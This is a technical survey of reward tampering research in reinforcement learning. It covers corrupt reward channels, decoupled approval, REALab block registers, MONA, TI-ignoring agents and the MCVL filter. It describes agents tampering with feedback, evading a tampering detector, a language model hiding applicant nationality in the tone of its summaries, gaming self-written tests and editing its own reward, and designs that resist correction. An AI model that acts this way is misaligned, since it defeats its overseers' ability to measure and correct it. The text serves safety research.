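A robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. The robot is rewarded for being in the shower only while it is there, so it never gets a reading about the shower from a working sensor. A Bayesian learner could discount the reading if its designers had modelled how water affects the sensor. A less demanding remedy is to ask a person, while the robot is in the kitchen, how good it is to be in the shower.

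The robot comes from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who formalized its problem as a corrupt reward Markov decision process. Each state s has a true reward R(s), which the intended reward function would give, and an observed reward R̂(s). Both lie between 0 and 1. A corruption function C_s turns the first into the second:

R̂(s) = C_s(R(s)).

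In the shower, the corruption function C_s makes the observed reward 1 whatever the true reward is, while in the kitchen it leaves the reward unchanged. The agent does not know the true reward function or the corruption function in advance. Its regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the environment from the start.

### Why observed reward is not enough

If the corruption function can be anything, no agent can do well in every environment. The proof pairs any environment with a second one, in which the true reward of each state is 1 − R(s) and the corruption function is adjusted so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent observes the same things in both environments, so it behaves the same way. If it collects true reward G over t steps in the first, it collects t − G in the second.

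Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could collect in the original. The most that any policy could collect in the mirror image is then t − m. The agent's regret is M − G in the original and

(t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

in the mirror image. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. But M − m is the regret of the worst possible policy in the original. Every agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half as large as the worst policy's. The robot, for example, cannot tell whether the reward for showering is false and the reward for baking cakes is real, or the other way round.

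Everitt and colleagues then made the problem easier by letting the agent travel anywhere and stay there, making high rewards common, and allowing at most two corrupt states. They still found environments in which a Bayesian agent that tries to maximize true reward has an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, the regret is 0.99 out of a possible 1. After exploring, the agent settles on the state that looks best given the observed rewards, and it cannot find out that this state is corrupt.

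An agent can reduce this loss without extra information by choosing at random among the states with high observed reward. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its average regret is at most about 0.06. This works only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

### Checking one state from another

Suppose the robot can be in a kitchen, a hall or a shower, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. It knows that every reward is 0 or 1 and that at most one room corrupts what it hears. In each room, it can ask about all three:

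| The robot is in the | Report on the kitchen | Report on the hall | Report on the shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shower | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary reinforcement learner gets a report on each room only from that room, and the reports are 1 for the kitchen, 0 for the hall and 1 for the shower. Either all three reports are right or exactly one is wrong, which gives four possible cases. The shower really is worth 1 in three of them, so the learner has no reason to avoid it.

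With the whole table, the robot can take a majority vote in each column, which gives the correct rewards of 1, 0 and 0. For the shower to be worth 1, both the kitchen and the hall would have to be corrupt, and the robot knows that at most one room is. More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by asking about it from more than 2q states. It can also learn the reward by asking from a single state that it knows to be safe, such as the laboratory where its designers built it.

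The vote works because the corruption depends on where the robot is. If people in every room overrate showers, the vote will confirm their mistake.

Some sources of feedback are better than others for learning about behaviour the agent has not carried out. Stories can describe almost any situation, wherever the agent hears them. Watching a person act mainly shows how that person values the states they can easily reach. Everitt and colleagues give an example of an agent that uses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and always misperceives the person's action in one state. The agent concludes that the person likes that state, so the agent stays there. It has no motive to corrupt the evidence, but all its evidence about the relative value of the states comes from the corrupt one.

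### One action to take and another to ask about

Asking about randomly chosen states wastes feedback on situations the agent may never encounter. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) instead ask about the agent's current state, but for an action chosen separately from the one the agent takes.

The feedback is approval, δ(s, k), a number that expresses how much a supervisor likes the idea of taking action k in state s. The supervisor is supposed to take the long-term consequences into account. The agent therefore doesn't need to add up future approval and simply learns to prefer the action with the highest approval now. At each step:

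1. The agent observes the current state, s.
2. It samples an action, a, from its policy.
3. It samples another action, k, from the same policy, independently of the first. This is its query.
4. It carries out a, and the world moves to a new state, s′.
5. It receives the supervisor's approval of k, possibly corrupted by what a did to the world.
6. It makes k more or less likely in proportion to the number it received.

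If the supervisor always gave feedback before the agent acted, the action could not corrupt its own evaluation. However, the supervisor would have to be available at every step. Decoupled approval has a similar effect but lets the supervisor give feedback later.

Assume that the corruption adds an amount c(s′), which depends on the new state but not on the query. The policy-gradient version updates the policy's parameters, θ, in proportion to

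(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) × ∇ log π(k | s),

where the last factor is the direction in which to change θ to make k more likely. Since a and k are independent, so are c(s′) and k, and the expected update splits into two parts:

E[δ(s, k) × ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The last expectation is zero. The probabilities of all the actions always sum to 1, so the changes that would make each action more likely cancel when weighted by those probabilities. Only the first part remains, which is the update the agent would get without any corruption.

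Here is an example with numbers from one of the paper's own tests. The agent can fetch a diamond, which has an approval of 1, or press a button, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next. It currently does each half the time. Let θ be a single number that makes pressing more likely as it rises. With a learning rate of 1, θ changes by half the feedback, upwards if the query was about pressing and downwards if it was about fetching. The four cases are equally likely:

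| Action taken | Action asked about | Feedback received | Change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Fetch | 1 | −0.5 |
| Fetch | Press | 0 | 0 |
| Press | Fetch | 11 | −5.5 |
| Press | Press | 10 | +5 |

The average change is −0.25, the same as if the button did nothing. An agent that always asks about the action it takes encounters only the cases in the first and last rows. Its average change is +2.25, so it learns to press the button. The bonus still makes the decoupled agent's individual updates much larger, and therefore noisier, so learning may take longer.

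Uesato and colleagues trained agents on this problem 100 times from random starting points. The decoupled policy-gradient agent chose the right action more than 80% of the time in 95 runs, while the agent without decoupling did so in none.

In Q-learning, the agent can learn to tamper even when its query is sampled independently of its action. It mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, so while that is pressing, it usually both presses and asks about pressing. Queries about pressing therefore tend to coincide with the bonus, and the estimate for pressing rises even though the query did not cause the bonus. No arrow leads from the query to the corruption, but both depend on the changing policy. The remedy is to make each update larger the less likely the agent was to make that query. The agent favoured the right action in 98% of runs with this correction and 15% without it.

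### When the corruption depends on the question

The proof holds even if tampering is large and permanent, as long as it shifts the feedback on every query by the same amount. If the button instead replaced every answer with 10, the steps after a press would contain no information, but their effects would still cancel on average. The average change in θ would be −0.125, so θ would move in the right direction but half as fast, and an agent that tampered at every step would learn nothing.

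Uesato and colleagues name the more serious exception, self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the feedback specifically for queries about themselves. Suppose the button adds 10 only when the query is about pressing. If the agent presses with probability p, the average change in θ is

p(1 − p)(10p − 1),

which is positive whenever p is above 0.1. An agent that presses half the time will therefore learn to press more. One that presses 5% of the time will learn to press less, because it rarely presses and asks about pressing at the same step. Without decoupling, the same button would attract the agent at any p. The threshold is the difference in approval divided by the bonus, so a bonus of 1,000 would lower it to 0.1%.

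This supports the researchers' suggestion that decoupling may still work if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough at the start, though they leave the proof to future work. So protection depends on the agent's initial behaviour and on how much an action can inflate its own apparent value.

Persuasion is likely to break the assumption behind decoupled approval. The robot that promised a luxurious afterlife to people who ask for rocks would raise its user's approval of gathering rocks without raising his approval of gathering diamonds. Asking about a separately sampled action would not cancel this, because the persuasion affects his answers about the two actions differently. The decoupled approval paper acknowledges that its assumption is too strong for many real settings.

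### Feedback stored in movable blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) tests agents in a simulated 3D world where the reward channel is unprotected, so they can tamper with it. Feedback reaches the agent through registers, which are physical objects in that world. The main type of register is a pair of blocks, and the distance between them along one axis encodes a number. The supervisor's program sets the distance, and the agent reads it. If the agent pushes or carries a block, it reads a different number. Moving one block corrupts a single reading, while moving the other corrupts all later readings.

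In the Unlock Door task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each in a large room. Standing on a sensor opens a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. The best strategy is to collect the small apples first.

Uesato and colleagues compared several agents on this task. A neural network that had learned the long-term value of actions from secure rewards played the supervisor, and it did not try to penalize tampering. They counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent read ever differed from the number supplied by more than 10. These results are from 2020:

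| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, trained with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

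The standard agent went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. The decoupled policy-gradient agent disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, probably mostly by accident, since the agent with secure rewards disturbed them just as often.

Most of the improvement came from approval without decoupling. Agents trained this way learned only from the feedback on the current action, so they gathered apples and grabbed a block when their route happened to take them next to one. Decoupling cut tampering from 18% to 6% for policy gradients. The increase in true reward from 13.4 to 13.7 is too small to mean much, since the researchers used two training runs per agent and reported differences of up to 1 between runs.

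In tests on an agent that had not trained against it, the tampering detector caught every episode with tampering. But the agent that did train against it learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

A second task, Seek-Avoid, gives less support to decoupling. The standard agent tampered in 68% of episodes, but all the approval agents, decoupled or not, tampered in 1% to 3%. The supervisor in that task had learned to disapprove of tampering, which seems to have been enough to prevent most of it without decoupling. On 1,000 randomly generated small environments, the decoupled policy-gradient agent earned more than 80% of its supervisor's reward in every environment, while the version without decoupling did so in 35%.

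Kumar and colleagues describe REALab as a unit test, in which an agent that tampers is a poor candidate for the real world but one that passes may still tamper elsewhere. The blocks have little to do with collecting apples, so some agents never discovered that they could move them, and the researchers had to place the blocks closer. By contrast, an assistant in ordinary applications has to talk to its supervisor to do its job. An agent also cannot use the blocks to permanently raise the feedback for particular actions only, so REALab provides little evidence about persistent self-aggrandizing behaviour. The platform could not easily test current-reward-function optimization either, because the agent would need to receive a whole reward function and two blocks encode a single number.

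### What the supervisor has to know

Decoupled approval avoids the main difficulty of Bayesian reward learning, which is specifying how likely each piece of feedback is under each form of tampering. Designers need only assume that the corruption belongs to a broad class, here one that shifts all answers equally. They also don't need a model that can predict what a user would have said under a safe policy. The method requires only a small change to a standard training program.

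But the supervisor has to do much of the planning. Suppose the agent has to open a gate now to reach a diamond ten steps later. Opening the gate has no value by itself, so the supervisor has to foresee the diamond and approve of opening the gate. In REALab, the supervising network could do this because it had already learned the task from secure rewards. Most applications that need a defence against tampering have no such network.

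Good approval is harder to give for actions the agent doesn't take, because the supervisor never sees what they would have led to. Uesato and colleagues add that good approval should depend on how competent the agent currently is. For example, opening a gate may be right for an agent that will then fetch a diamond, but pointless for one that will get lost on the way. Supervisors would therefore have to change their approval as the agent improved, which they may find unnatural.

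A Bayesian learner has a reason to keep its feedback reliable. A decoupled approval agent is indifferent to this, so it will knock over a register that stands in its way unless the supervisor objects. Both approaches can fail if their assumptions about the feedback are wrong. However, Bayesian learning can represent a supervisor who makes mistakes, while decoupled approval assumes that uncorrupted feedback is correct.

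### Approval in language models

The box-pushing experiment with a blocked camera came from a larger study of approval-based training, in which Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method, MONA, on the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. Like decoupled approval, MONA optimizes each step separately and relies on a supervisor's foresight, but the supervisor gives feedback on the action the agent takes.

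In one task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that all had the same answer, which made it easy to pass them without solving the problem. A model trained with MONA earned less observed reward but did better on tests it had not written.

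In another task, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing the nationality in an application did not affect its performance.

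The researchers then changed how MONA's approval worked in the loan task. Instead of having a language model rate each summary, they gave the summary to a frozen decision-maker and used the quality of its decision as approval. The hidden signals returned, because the frozen model also responded to the tone. This is an important limit for decoupled approval too, because an obvious way to help a supervisor who lacks foresight is to let an assistant try out an action and show the supervisor the result. Approval has to depend on whether the plan seems good in advance, or the agent can again gain by influencing what happens next.

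MONA also leaves the agent with a motive to mislead the supervisor about its current action. Asking the supervisor about a separately sampled action would help if the agent's action corrupted the feedback channel, but not if the proposal itself was misleading, because the supervisor would still see the proposal when asked to evaluate it.

The drawback is that the agent cannot learn good strategies that its supervisor fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. A supervisor scoring moves in advance would probably have discouraged it. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, and presented it as preparation for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

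Real applications would probably need approval from a learned model, which is still largely untested. Heath's short pilots trained the agent too briefly to settle whether such approval prevents tampering. They used two classifiers, one predicting whether a move belonged to intended behaviour and the other whether it belonged to tampering. The difference between the two predictions served as approval. In the best run, the classifiers had learned from only 512 examples.

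## Combining the designs, and what the combination still depends on

A robot that can reach both the tile and the lens needs two remedies, because scoring every future with the present reward function does not address tape on the lens, and scoring beliefs instead of images does not address a flipped tile. Everitt and Hutter argue that designers can combine the remedies because each changes a different part of the decision. Any planner has to predict what a policy would lead to and score that prediction. Current-reward-function optimization changes which function scores the prediction, belief-based reward changes that function's input, and TI-ignoring planning changes the prediction itself.

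Their 2019 appendix puts several of the problems into one set of equations, in which human feedback trains the reward function, the reward function scores the current observation, and the agent acts on its record of the past. The equations omit the camera's setting and any action that directly rewrites the reward function, though the main text allows such actions. To cover every route, they must also let the action A_t change the reward function, Θ_{t+1}, and the camera's setting, Θ^O_{t+1}.

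### One agent from the parts

The appendix to the 2021 revision assembles the remedies into one agent. At time k, it picks the policy π with the highest expected value of

the sum of R(B_t; Θ_k), for t = k, …, m.

B_t is the belief state that the agent's present predictive model, Θ^PM_k, would form at time t, and the agent assumes that it will follow π until the episode ends. Its calculation therefore holds the reward function, the model and the policy fixed. Here is what happens to each tampering path:

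- **Rewriting the function** (A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2) and **swaying the feedback** (A_1 → S_2 → D_2 → Θ_2 → R_2) both need an arrow from Θ_2 to the reward. The agent scores with Θ_1, so there is no such arrow.
- **Protecting the function** (A_1 → Θ_2 → A_2 → S_3 → B_3 → R_3) needs Θ_2 to matter to the next action. The agent plans as if it would go on choosing by Θ_1, so one can delete the arrow from Θ_2 to A_2.
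- **Changing the model** (A_1 → Θ^PM_2 → B_3 → R_3) fails because the present model forms B_3 in the agent's calculation.
- **Faking the input** (A_1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2 → B_2 → R_2) survives.

The last path remains because camera images still affect the agent's beliefs. The agent has no reason to use the tape only if its model tracks the tape and its reward function does not reward uncertainty. Both conditions depend on numbers that a causal diagram does not include.

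The grids from earlier sections show what each part contributes. The table gives the score per step for four outcomes. In the last two, the goal area is empty.

| Objective | Diamond delivered | Diamond and rock delivered, rock tile flipped | Four fakes on the lens | Beliefs rewritten to show four diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scores with the later reward function | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
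| Scores images instead of beliefs | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Scores beliefs as the later self holds them | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Leaving out any one part makes a different kind of tampering the best plan.

### Restating the task in terms of beliefs

The combined agent pursues its present reward function even if that function is wrong, and it has no reason to find out whether it is. Uninfluenceable learning gives it a reason by basing the reward on Θ*, what the user actually wants, so that the reward becomes R(B_t; Θ*). But Θ* was a rule about states of the world, such as "diamonds are good", while B_t, the agent's beliefs, is a string of numbers from a particular model. The designers therefore have to restate the intended task as a function of those beliefs.

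For a small grid, the reward can be the average over the states the agent considers possible:

R(B_t; Θ*) = the sum over s of B_t(s) × R(s; Θ*).

This works if B_t lists a probability for each state that people can name. A neural network's belief state is instead a set of numbers without such labels. Θ* then has to mean the function from those numbers to reward that the user would endorse if he understood them. His feedback is only indirect evidence about that function, because he reacts to rooms and diamonds rather than to the numbers.

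The restated Θ* also depends on the agent's model, as well as on the user. The two models discussed earlier represent the same confidence as (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), so the right reward function for one has the opposite sign from the right function for the other. An agent that can influence its own retraining can therefore influence which function is correct, which uninfluenceable learning was supposed to rule out. Defining Θ* relative to the present model, and having the agent plan as if that model will stay in use, avoids this. The guarantee about feedback then depends on how the agent treats changes to its predictive model.

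Everitt and Hutter propose making the agent TI-ignoring about its learning process. When predicting later rewards, the agent can plan as if its learning rule and predictive model will stay as they are now, while taking changes in the user's feedback into account. Representing this in a causal influence diagram takes extra work, because these diagrams assume that all decision-makers share the same probabilities, and a later self with a new learning rule would not share the current agent's. The Harsanyi transformation, a standard conversion in game theory, represents such differences as differences in information.

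In practice, it may be hard to tell whether a message belongs to X or Y. Suppose an engineer wants the agent to disregard the fool. If she says so through the feedback channel, the agent treats her statement as evidence and has a reason to seek more like it. If she patches the likelihood, the agent is indifferent to the patch and won't stop anyone from undoing it.

### Which design closes which route

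In this table, "open" means that the agent can do better on its own objective by using the route. Misreading is different because it is an error in the objective and doesn't require the agent to have a motive. The last two columns each add a feature to the TI-ignoring agent, one after the other.

| Route | Standard | TI-considering | TI-ignoring | With world-model utility | With uninfluenceable learning as well |
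|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function rewritten | Open | Open, to keep the function as it is | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Feedback manipulated | Open | Open, to prevent changes | Closed | Closed | Closed if the likelihood is right |
| Inputs faked | Open | Open | Open | Closed if the reward reads the right beliefs | Closed if the reward reads the right beliefs |
| Beliefs altered | Closed | Open, to mislead a later self | Closed | Closed | Closed |
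| Beliefs misread | Does not arise | Does not arise | Does not arise | Possible | Possible |
| User's wishes extracted by force | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open |

The entry for altered beliefs in the TI-considering column conflicts with Everitt and Hutter's claim that none of their agents has an incentive to tamper with beliefs. Their argument concerns an agent that would like to believe its reward is higher. But an agent that values rocks might expect an expert to switch it to valuing diamonds and be unable to lock the door. It could then record the rocks as diamonds, so that its later self, looking for diamonds, would gather rocks, which its present reward function values. In their diagrams, a later self with a different reward function counts as another agent, and an agent can have a motive to control something because doing so influences another agent's decision.

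In the final column, the agent no longer has an incentive to get a particular answer from the user, but it now has an incentive to get some answer. World-model utility can strengthen this incentive. If the designers give reward only when the agent is confident that the diamond is in the closed room, the agent also has an incentive to make somebody open the door.

Everitt and Hutter also suggest an ensemble of the TI-ignoring, uninfluenceable and counterfactual designs, whose members vote on policies or veto one another's suggestions. A TI-ignoring agent would start a diamond-making machine that nobody can stop, but the uninfluenceable (Bayesian) member could veto it. The TI-ignoring member would veto interrogating the user, because the answer would not change its score. But it would veto a polite question for the same reason, so the members would need some rule for allowing questions.

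### When better beliefs spoil the feedback

Hardly anyone could write a reward function over a neural network's belief states by hand, so designers would have to train it on human feedback, which makes tampering through feedback possible again. A TI-ignoring agent still has no motive to manipulate that feedback, but it can corrupt it by accident, for example through faked observations.

Suppose the user watches the goal area on a screen connected to the agent's camera. On its way there, the agent walks over the tile that adds fake diamonds. It then delivers a rock, the user sees diamonds, and he says "good". A naive reward model over beliefs pairs his praise with the agent's belief at that moment that the goal area contains a rock. If he answers correctly 90% of the time and the model started at 50%, its probability that he wants rocks rises to 90%.

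A reward model that scored images would have paired the praise with a picture of diamonds, which would at least be a correct example for scoring images. Here the agent's accurate beliefs make the learned function worse, because the user's praise for the picture is paired with what the agent believes is really there.

The same beliefs could repair the damage. The agent knows about the tape, so a Bayesian learner can ask how likely the user was to say "good" given what he could see. If it is certain that the tape was on, his praise counts as evidence for diamonds, with probability 0.9. If it is only 80% sure, the likelihoods are

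- wants diamonds: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
- wants rocks: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

and the probability that he wants diamonds is 0.74. So the world model and the reward learner can help each other, provided that the likelihood includes the user's view of the scene. Designers would have to supply that part, and for real users they would seldom know enough to get it right.

### Three conditions on the reward function

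The 2021 revision states that the claims about current-reward-function agents assume a reward function that is private, uninformative and state-based. Each of these assumptions can fail in an ordinary-looking environment.

**Private** means that the function's setting affects the world only through the agent's own choices. Everitt and Hutter point to open-source game theory, which studies programs that can read each other's code. There, changing one's reward function can be essential to making a good contract. Suppose the grid has one diamond and three rocks within reach, and a second robot guards a gate with two more diamonds behind it. It opens the gate only for agents whose tiles reward rocks. Score the goal area once, at the end, by the original function:

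| Plan | What the TI-ignoring agent expects | What actually happens |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the tile, deliver one diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Flip the rock tile, collect all three diamonds | 3 | 0 |

The TI-ignoring agent flips the tile because it expects to keep avoiding rocks. Once the tile reads +1, it delivers the three rocks as well. A TI-considering agent foresees this and leaves the tile alone. If there were five diamonds behind the gate, it would flip the tile too, since 6 − 3 is more than 1.

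**Uninformative** means that the agent can't learn anything useful about the world from the function's setting. Suppose an agent with no memory sees a diamond behind one of two doors and has to choose a door at the next step. It could use the rock tile to record the location, leaving it at −1 for "left" and flipping it for "right". This raises its chance of finding the diamond from one half to certainty. A TI-ignoring agent sees no downside to the flip, because it plans as if it will go on valuing rocks at −1. When the diamond is on the right, it opens the correct door and then starts hauling rocks. Updates from people can also be informative. If designers lower the reward for using a corridor because they have found a hole in the floor, the agent can learn about the hole from the update.

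**State-based** means that the score depends on the ordinary state of the world and not on what the reward function will be later. Suppose the designers add a small bonus for a high figure on the performance dashboard, which displays the observed reward. The present function now rewards whatever figure the later function puts on the dashboard, so the path A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2 is open again. In the grid, the tiles only hold +1 or −1, so the dashboard would have to count for more than the rocks to make tampering worthwhile. On a real computer, the agent might be able to write a function that returns a million, and even a weight of 0.001 would then give a bonus of 1,000.

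Belief-based reward makes this last condition easier to violate. A belief state covers everything the agent models, which may include the tiles and the dashboard. A reward function trained on belief states could therefore depend partly on the agent's beliefs about the reward function, and the designers might not notice if they can't interpret those beliefs.

The formal claims also assume that time comes in steps the agent cannot alter. Everitt and Hutter observe that an agent able to alter them could run the steps faster when reward is high and slower when it is low. A delivered diamond earns 1 per step, so doubling the number of steps would double the reward from it, and fixing Θ_k does not prevent that.

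### Reward predictors that have seen tampering

Some agents plan with a predictor trained on the rewards they have received. Until someone steps on the rock tile, every rock in the data has earned −1, so the predictor returns −1 for a rock in any state, and the agent behaves like a current-reward-function agent, largely by luck. Once someone accidentally flips the tile's setting and delivering a rock earns +1, a predictor that receives the setting as input can learn that tampering increases reward.

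Hiding the tile from the predictor only delays this. If a fraction f of the rocks in the data earned +1 and the rest earned −1, the predictor settles on the average,

−1 + 2f,

which is positive once more than half the data come from after a flip. If a flipped tile paid +10 per rock, the average would be −1 + 11f, and one tampered reward in eleven would bring it to zero. A predictor can therefore stand in for the current reward function only if somebody keeps tampered rewards out of its training data.

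### Modification-Considering Value Learning

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built a filter for this purpose. Their method, MCVL, works with value-based agents, which learn an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. Such an agent stores its experience as transitions, each made up of a state, an action, the reward received and the next state, and trains on random samples from the store. MCVL treats each new transition as a proposed change to the agent's values:

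1. It compares the reward received with the prediction of a learned reward model. If they nearly agree, it stores the transition.
2. Otherwise it makes two copies of the agent's networks. One trains for a while on the stored data alone, and the other trains equally long on the same data plus the new transition.
3. It runs both resulting policies from the same starting states and scores them with the present reward model and the present Q, neither of which changes during the comparison.
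4. It keeps the transition if the policy trained on it scores at least as high as the other. If not, it discards the transition and resets the environment.

The score for a simulated run of n steps is

the sum of γ^t × R_ψ(s_t, a_t) for t = 0, …, n − 1, plus γ^n × Q(s_n, a_n),

where R_ψ is the reward model and γ the discount factor. In the researchers' rocks-and-diamonds grid, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. The copy that trains on a +10 learns to push rocks. The present reward model still values a rock at −1, so that copy scores lower, and MCVL throws the transition away.

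Step 2 needs long training, between 500 and 7,500 updates depending on the gridworld. Opryshko and colleagues also tried comparing the policy before and after a single update, but this did not reliably prevent cheating. The policy changes only after Q has begun to rate the new behaviour higher, and by then the scorer rates it higher too.

They tested the method in four gridworlds and in three simulated robots, with ten random seeds each. The benchmark was an agent trained on the true reward, which MCVL never receives. MCVL's final true performance was comparable to the benchmark's in all seven tasks, while ordinary training learned to cheat. To find out how much of this came from the filter, the researchers also ran a simpler control, which freezes the reward model after pretraining, trains on its predictions and filters nothing:

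| Task | How the agent can cheat | Frozen reward model, no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell pays a false +5, and using it repeatedly moves the box the wrong way | Matches the benchmark |
| Absent Supervisor | The penalty for a shortcut depends on whether a supervisor is present | Falls far below it |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every tomato look watered | Observed reward rises, true performance drops |
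| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch makes rocks pay +10 | Matches |
| Reacher | Holding a robot arm in one small region for 15 frames pays 50 | Matches |
| Ant | Hitting the ground hard at speed triggers a sensor bonus | Matches on average, with one collapse in ten seeds |
| HalfCheetah | Running fast with the front end low triggers a sensor bonus | Matches |

The frozen model is close to the simplest form of the original idea, which is to score everything with the initial reward function. That was enough in five of the seven tasks, so the evidence that the filter itself helps comes mainly from Absent Supervisor, where nine of the ten frozen-model runs ended below the worst benchmark run. The control's reward model has to be frozen because, if it kept learning without a filter, it would learn to predict the bonus.

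MCVL handled the input tampering in Tomato Watering only because the researchers gave the scorer a simulator that tracks which tomatoes are really wet. In effect, they supplied the accurate world model that belief-based reward requires. The control had no use for such a simulator, so the researchers do not consider the comparison fair there. All the other main experiments also scored policies with the environment's true dynamics. A learned simulator worked as well in Box Moving, a very small task and the only one where they tried it.

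The researchers prove a guarantee for a scorer that is never wrong by more than ε about a policy's true return. If MCVL accepts a transition, the policy trained on it is at most 2ε worse than the alternative. The bound on ε depends on the largest error in the reward model, ε_R, and in the value estimates, ε_Q:

ε ≤ (1 − γ^n) / (1 − γ) × ε_R + γ^n × ε_Q.

With the default gridworld settings of γ = 0.95 and n = 30, ε is about 15.7 × ε_R + 0.21 × ε_Q. If the reward model is never off by more than 0.05 and the values are never off by more than 1, ε is about 1, and an accepted transition can lower the return by up to 2, when the highest possible return is 20. The researchers expect the real loss to be smaller because the same scorer evaluates both policies, so its errors partly cancel. But the guarantee applies to each comparison separately, and training makes many of them. It also assumes that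 the reward model is nearly right about states where the agent cheats, which is most of what one would like to establish.

That accuracy comes from the initial data. MCVL needs transitions without cheating. The researchers collected these from gridworlds with the cheat removed and, for the robots, from random movement, which rarely triggers the bonus. Without pretraining, MCVL did no better than the ordinary learner. Even a purely visual change, from one supervisor on the grid to ten, made the filter less consistent. The filter also lets through any exploit that the reward model already rates highly. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to collect the same boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. The filter would allow this if its reward model had learned to rate boosts highly.

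The checks made training on the robots 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. For HalfCheetah, a run went from 65 minutes to 272.

MCVL also somewhat resists correction, as the TI-considering agent does. If designers really changed their minds and began to reward rocks, the new rewards would look just like those from the flipped switch, and the filter would discard them. The researchers' closest test was a version of Box Moving in which the +5 didn't interfere with the old goal, and there MCVL accepted everything. They acknowledge that a badly calibrated starting point can entrench bad preferences. Users would need a separate, trusted way to announce a change of goal.

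### Policies that never consult a reward function

When the agent inside MCVL acts, it looks up its Q-values and takes the best action, without scoring possible futures. Most policies trained by reinforcement, including language models, also act without scoring futures, because the reward shapes the network during training and plays no direct part afterwards. The definition of current-reward-function optimization refers to the reward function in force when the agent chooses, but such a policy does no calculation with Θ_k at that moment.

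The property can still hold for the training program. Suppose a coding agent can edit the tests that grade it. If the program computes reward by running the tests as the agent left them, training reinforces the edits. If it instead runs its own copy of the tests on the agent's code, the edits do not raise the reward. The program then uses R(S_t; Θ_k) with a Θ_k that the agent's actions do not change. It still needs an accurate record of S_t, so an agent that can falsify the logs can still tamper with the reward function's input. Belief-based reward is harder to transfer, since many policies have no separate predictive model whose beliefs a reward function could read.

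The choice of algorithm may also determine how the policy treats changes to its objective. Everitt and Hutter, citing work by Orseau and Armstrong, suggest that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring, because it estimates an action's value as if the agent will afterwards do what currently looks best. The related algorithm SARSA may be naturally TI-considering, because it uses the action the agent actually takes next. Neither property helps if the rewards in the updates come from a function the agent has rewritten.

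With MCVL, the agent still steps on the switch while exploring, because the filter only prevents it from learning to go back. In the experiments, a reset then undid the damage. When rocks could not be moved back out of the goal area, comparing the two policies from that point gave the same result every time, so the researchers had to compare them from the start of the episode. A robot in a warehouse has no reset, so its designers would have to find the altered reward function and restore it themselves.

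Removing the reward for tampering also does not guarantee a policy that never tampers. Incentive analysis describes what is optimal under an objective, but a trained network does whatever its training instilled, even in situations the training never covered. In Anthropic's experiments, a language model edited its own reward in an environment where it had received no training. It had never been rewarded for that edit, so a clean copy of the reward function in that environment would have made no difference.
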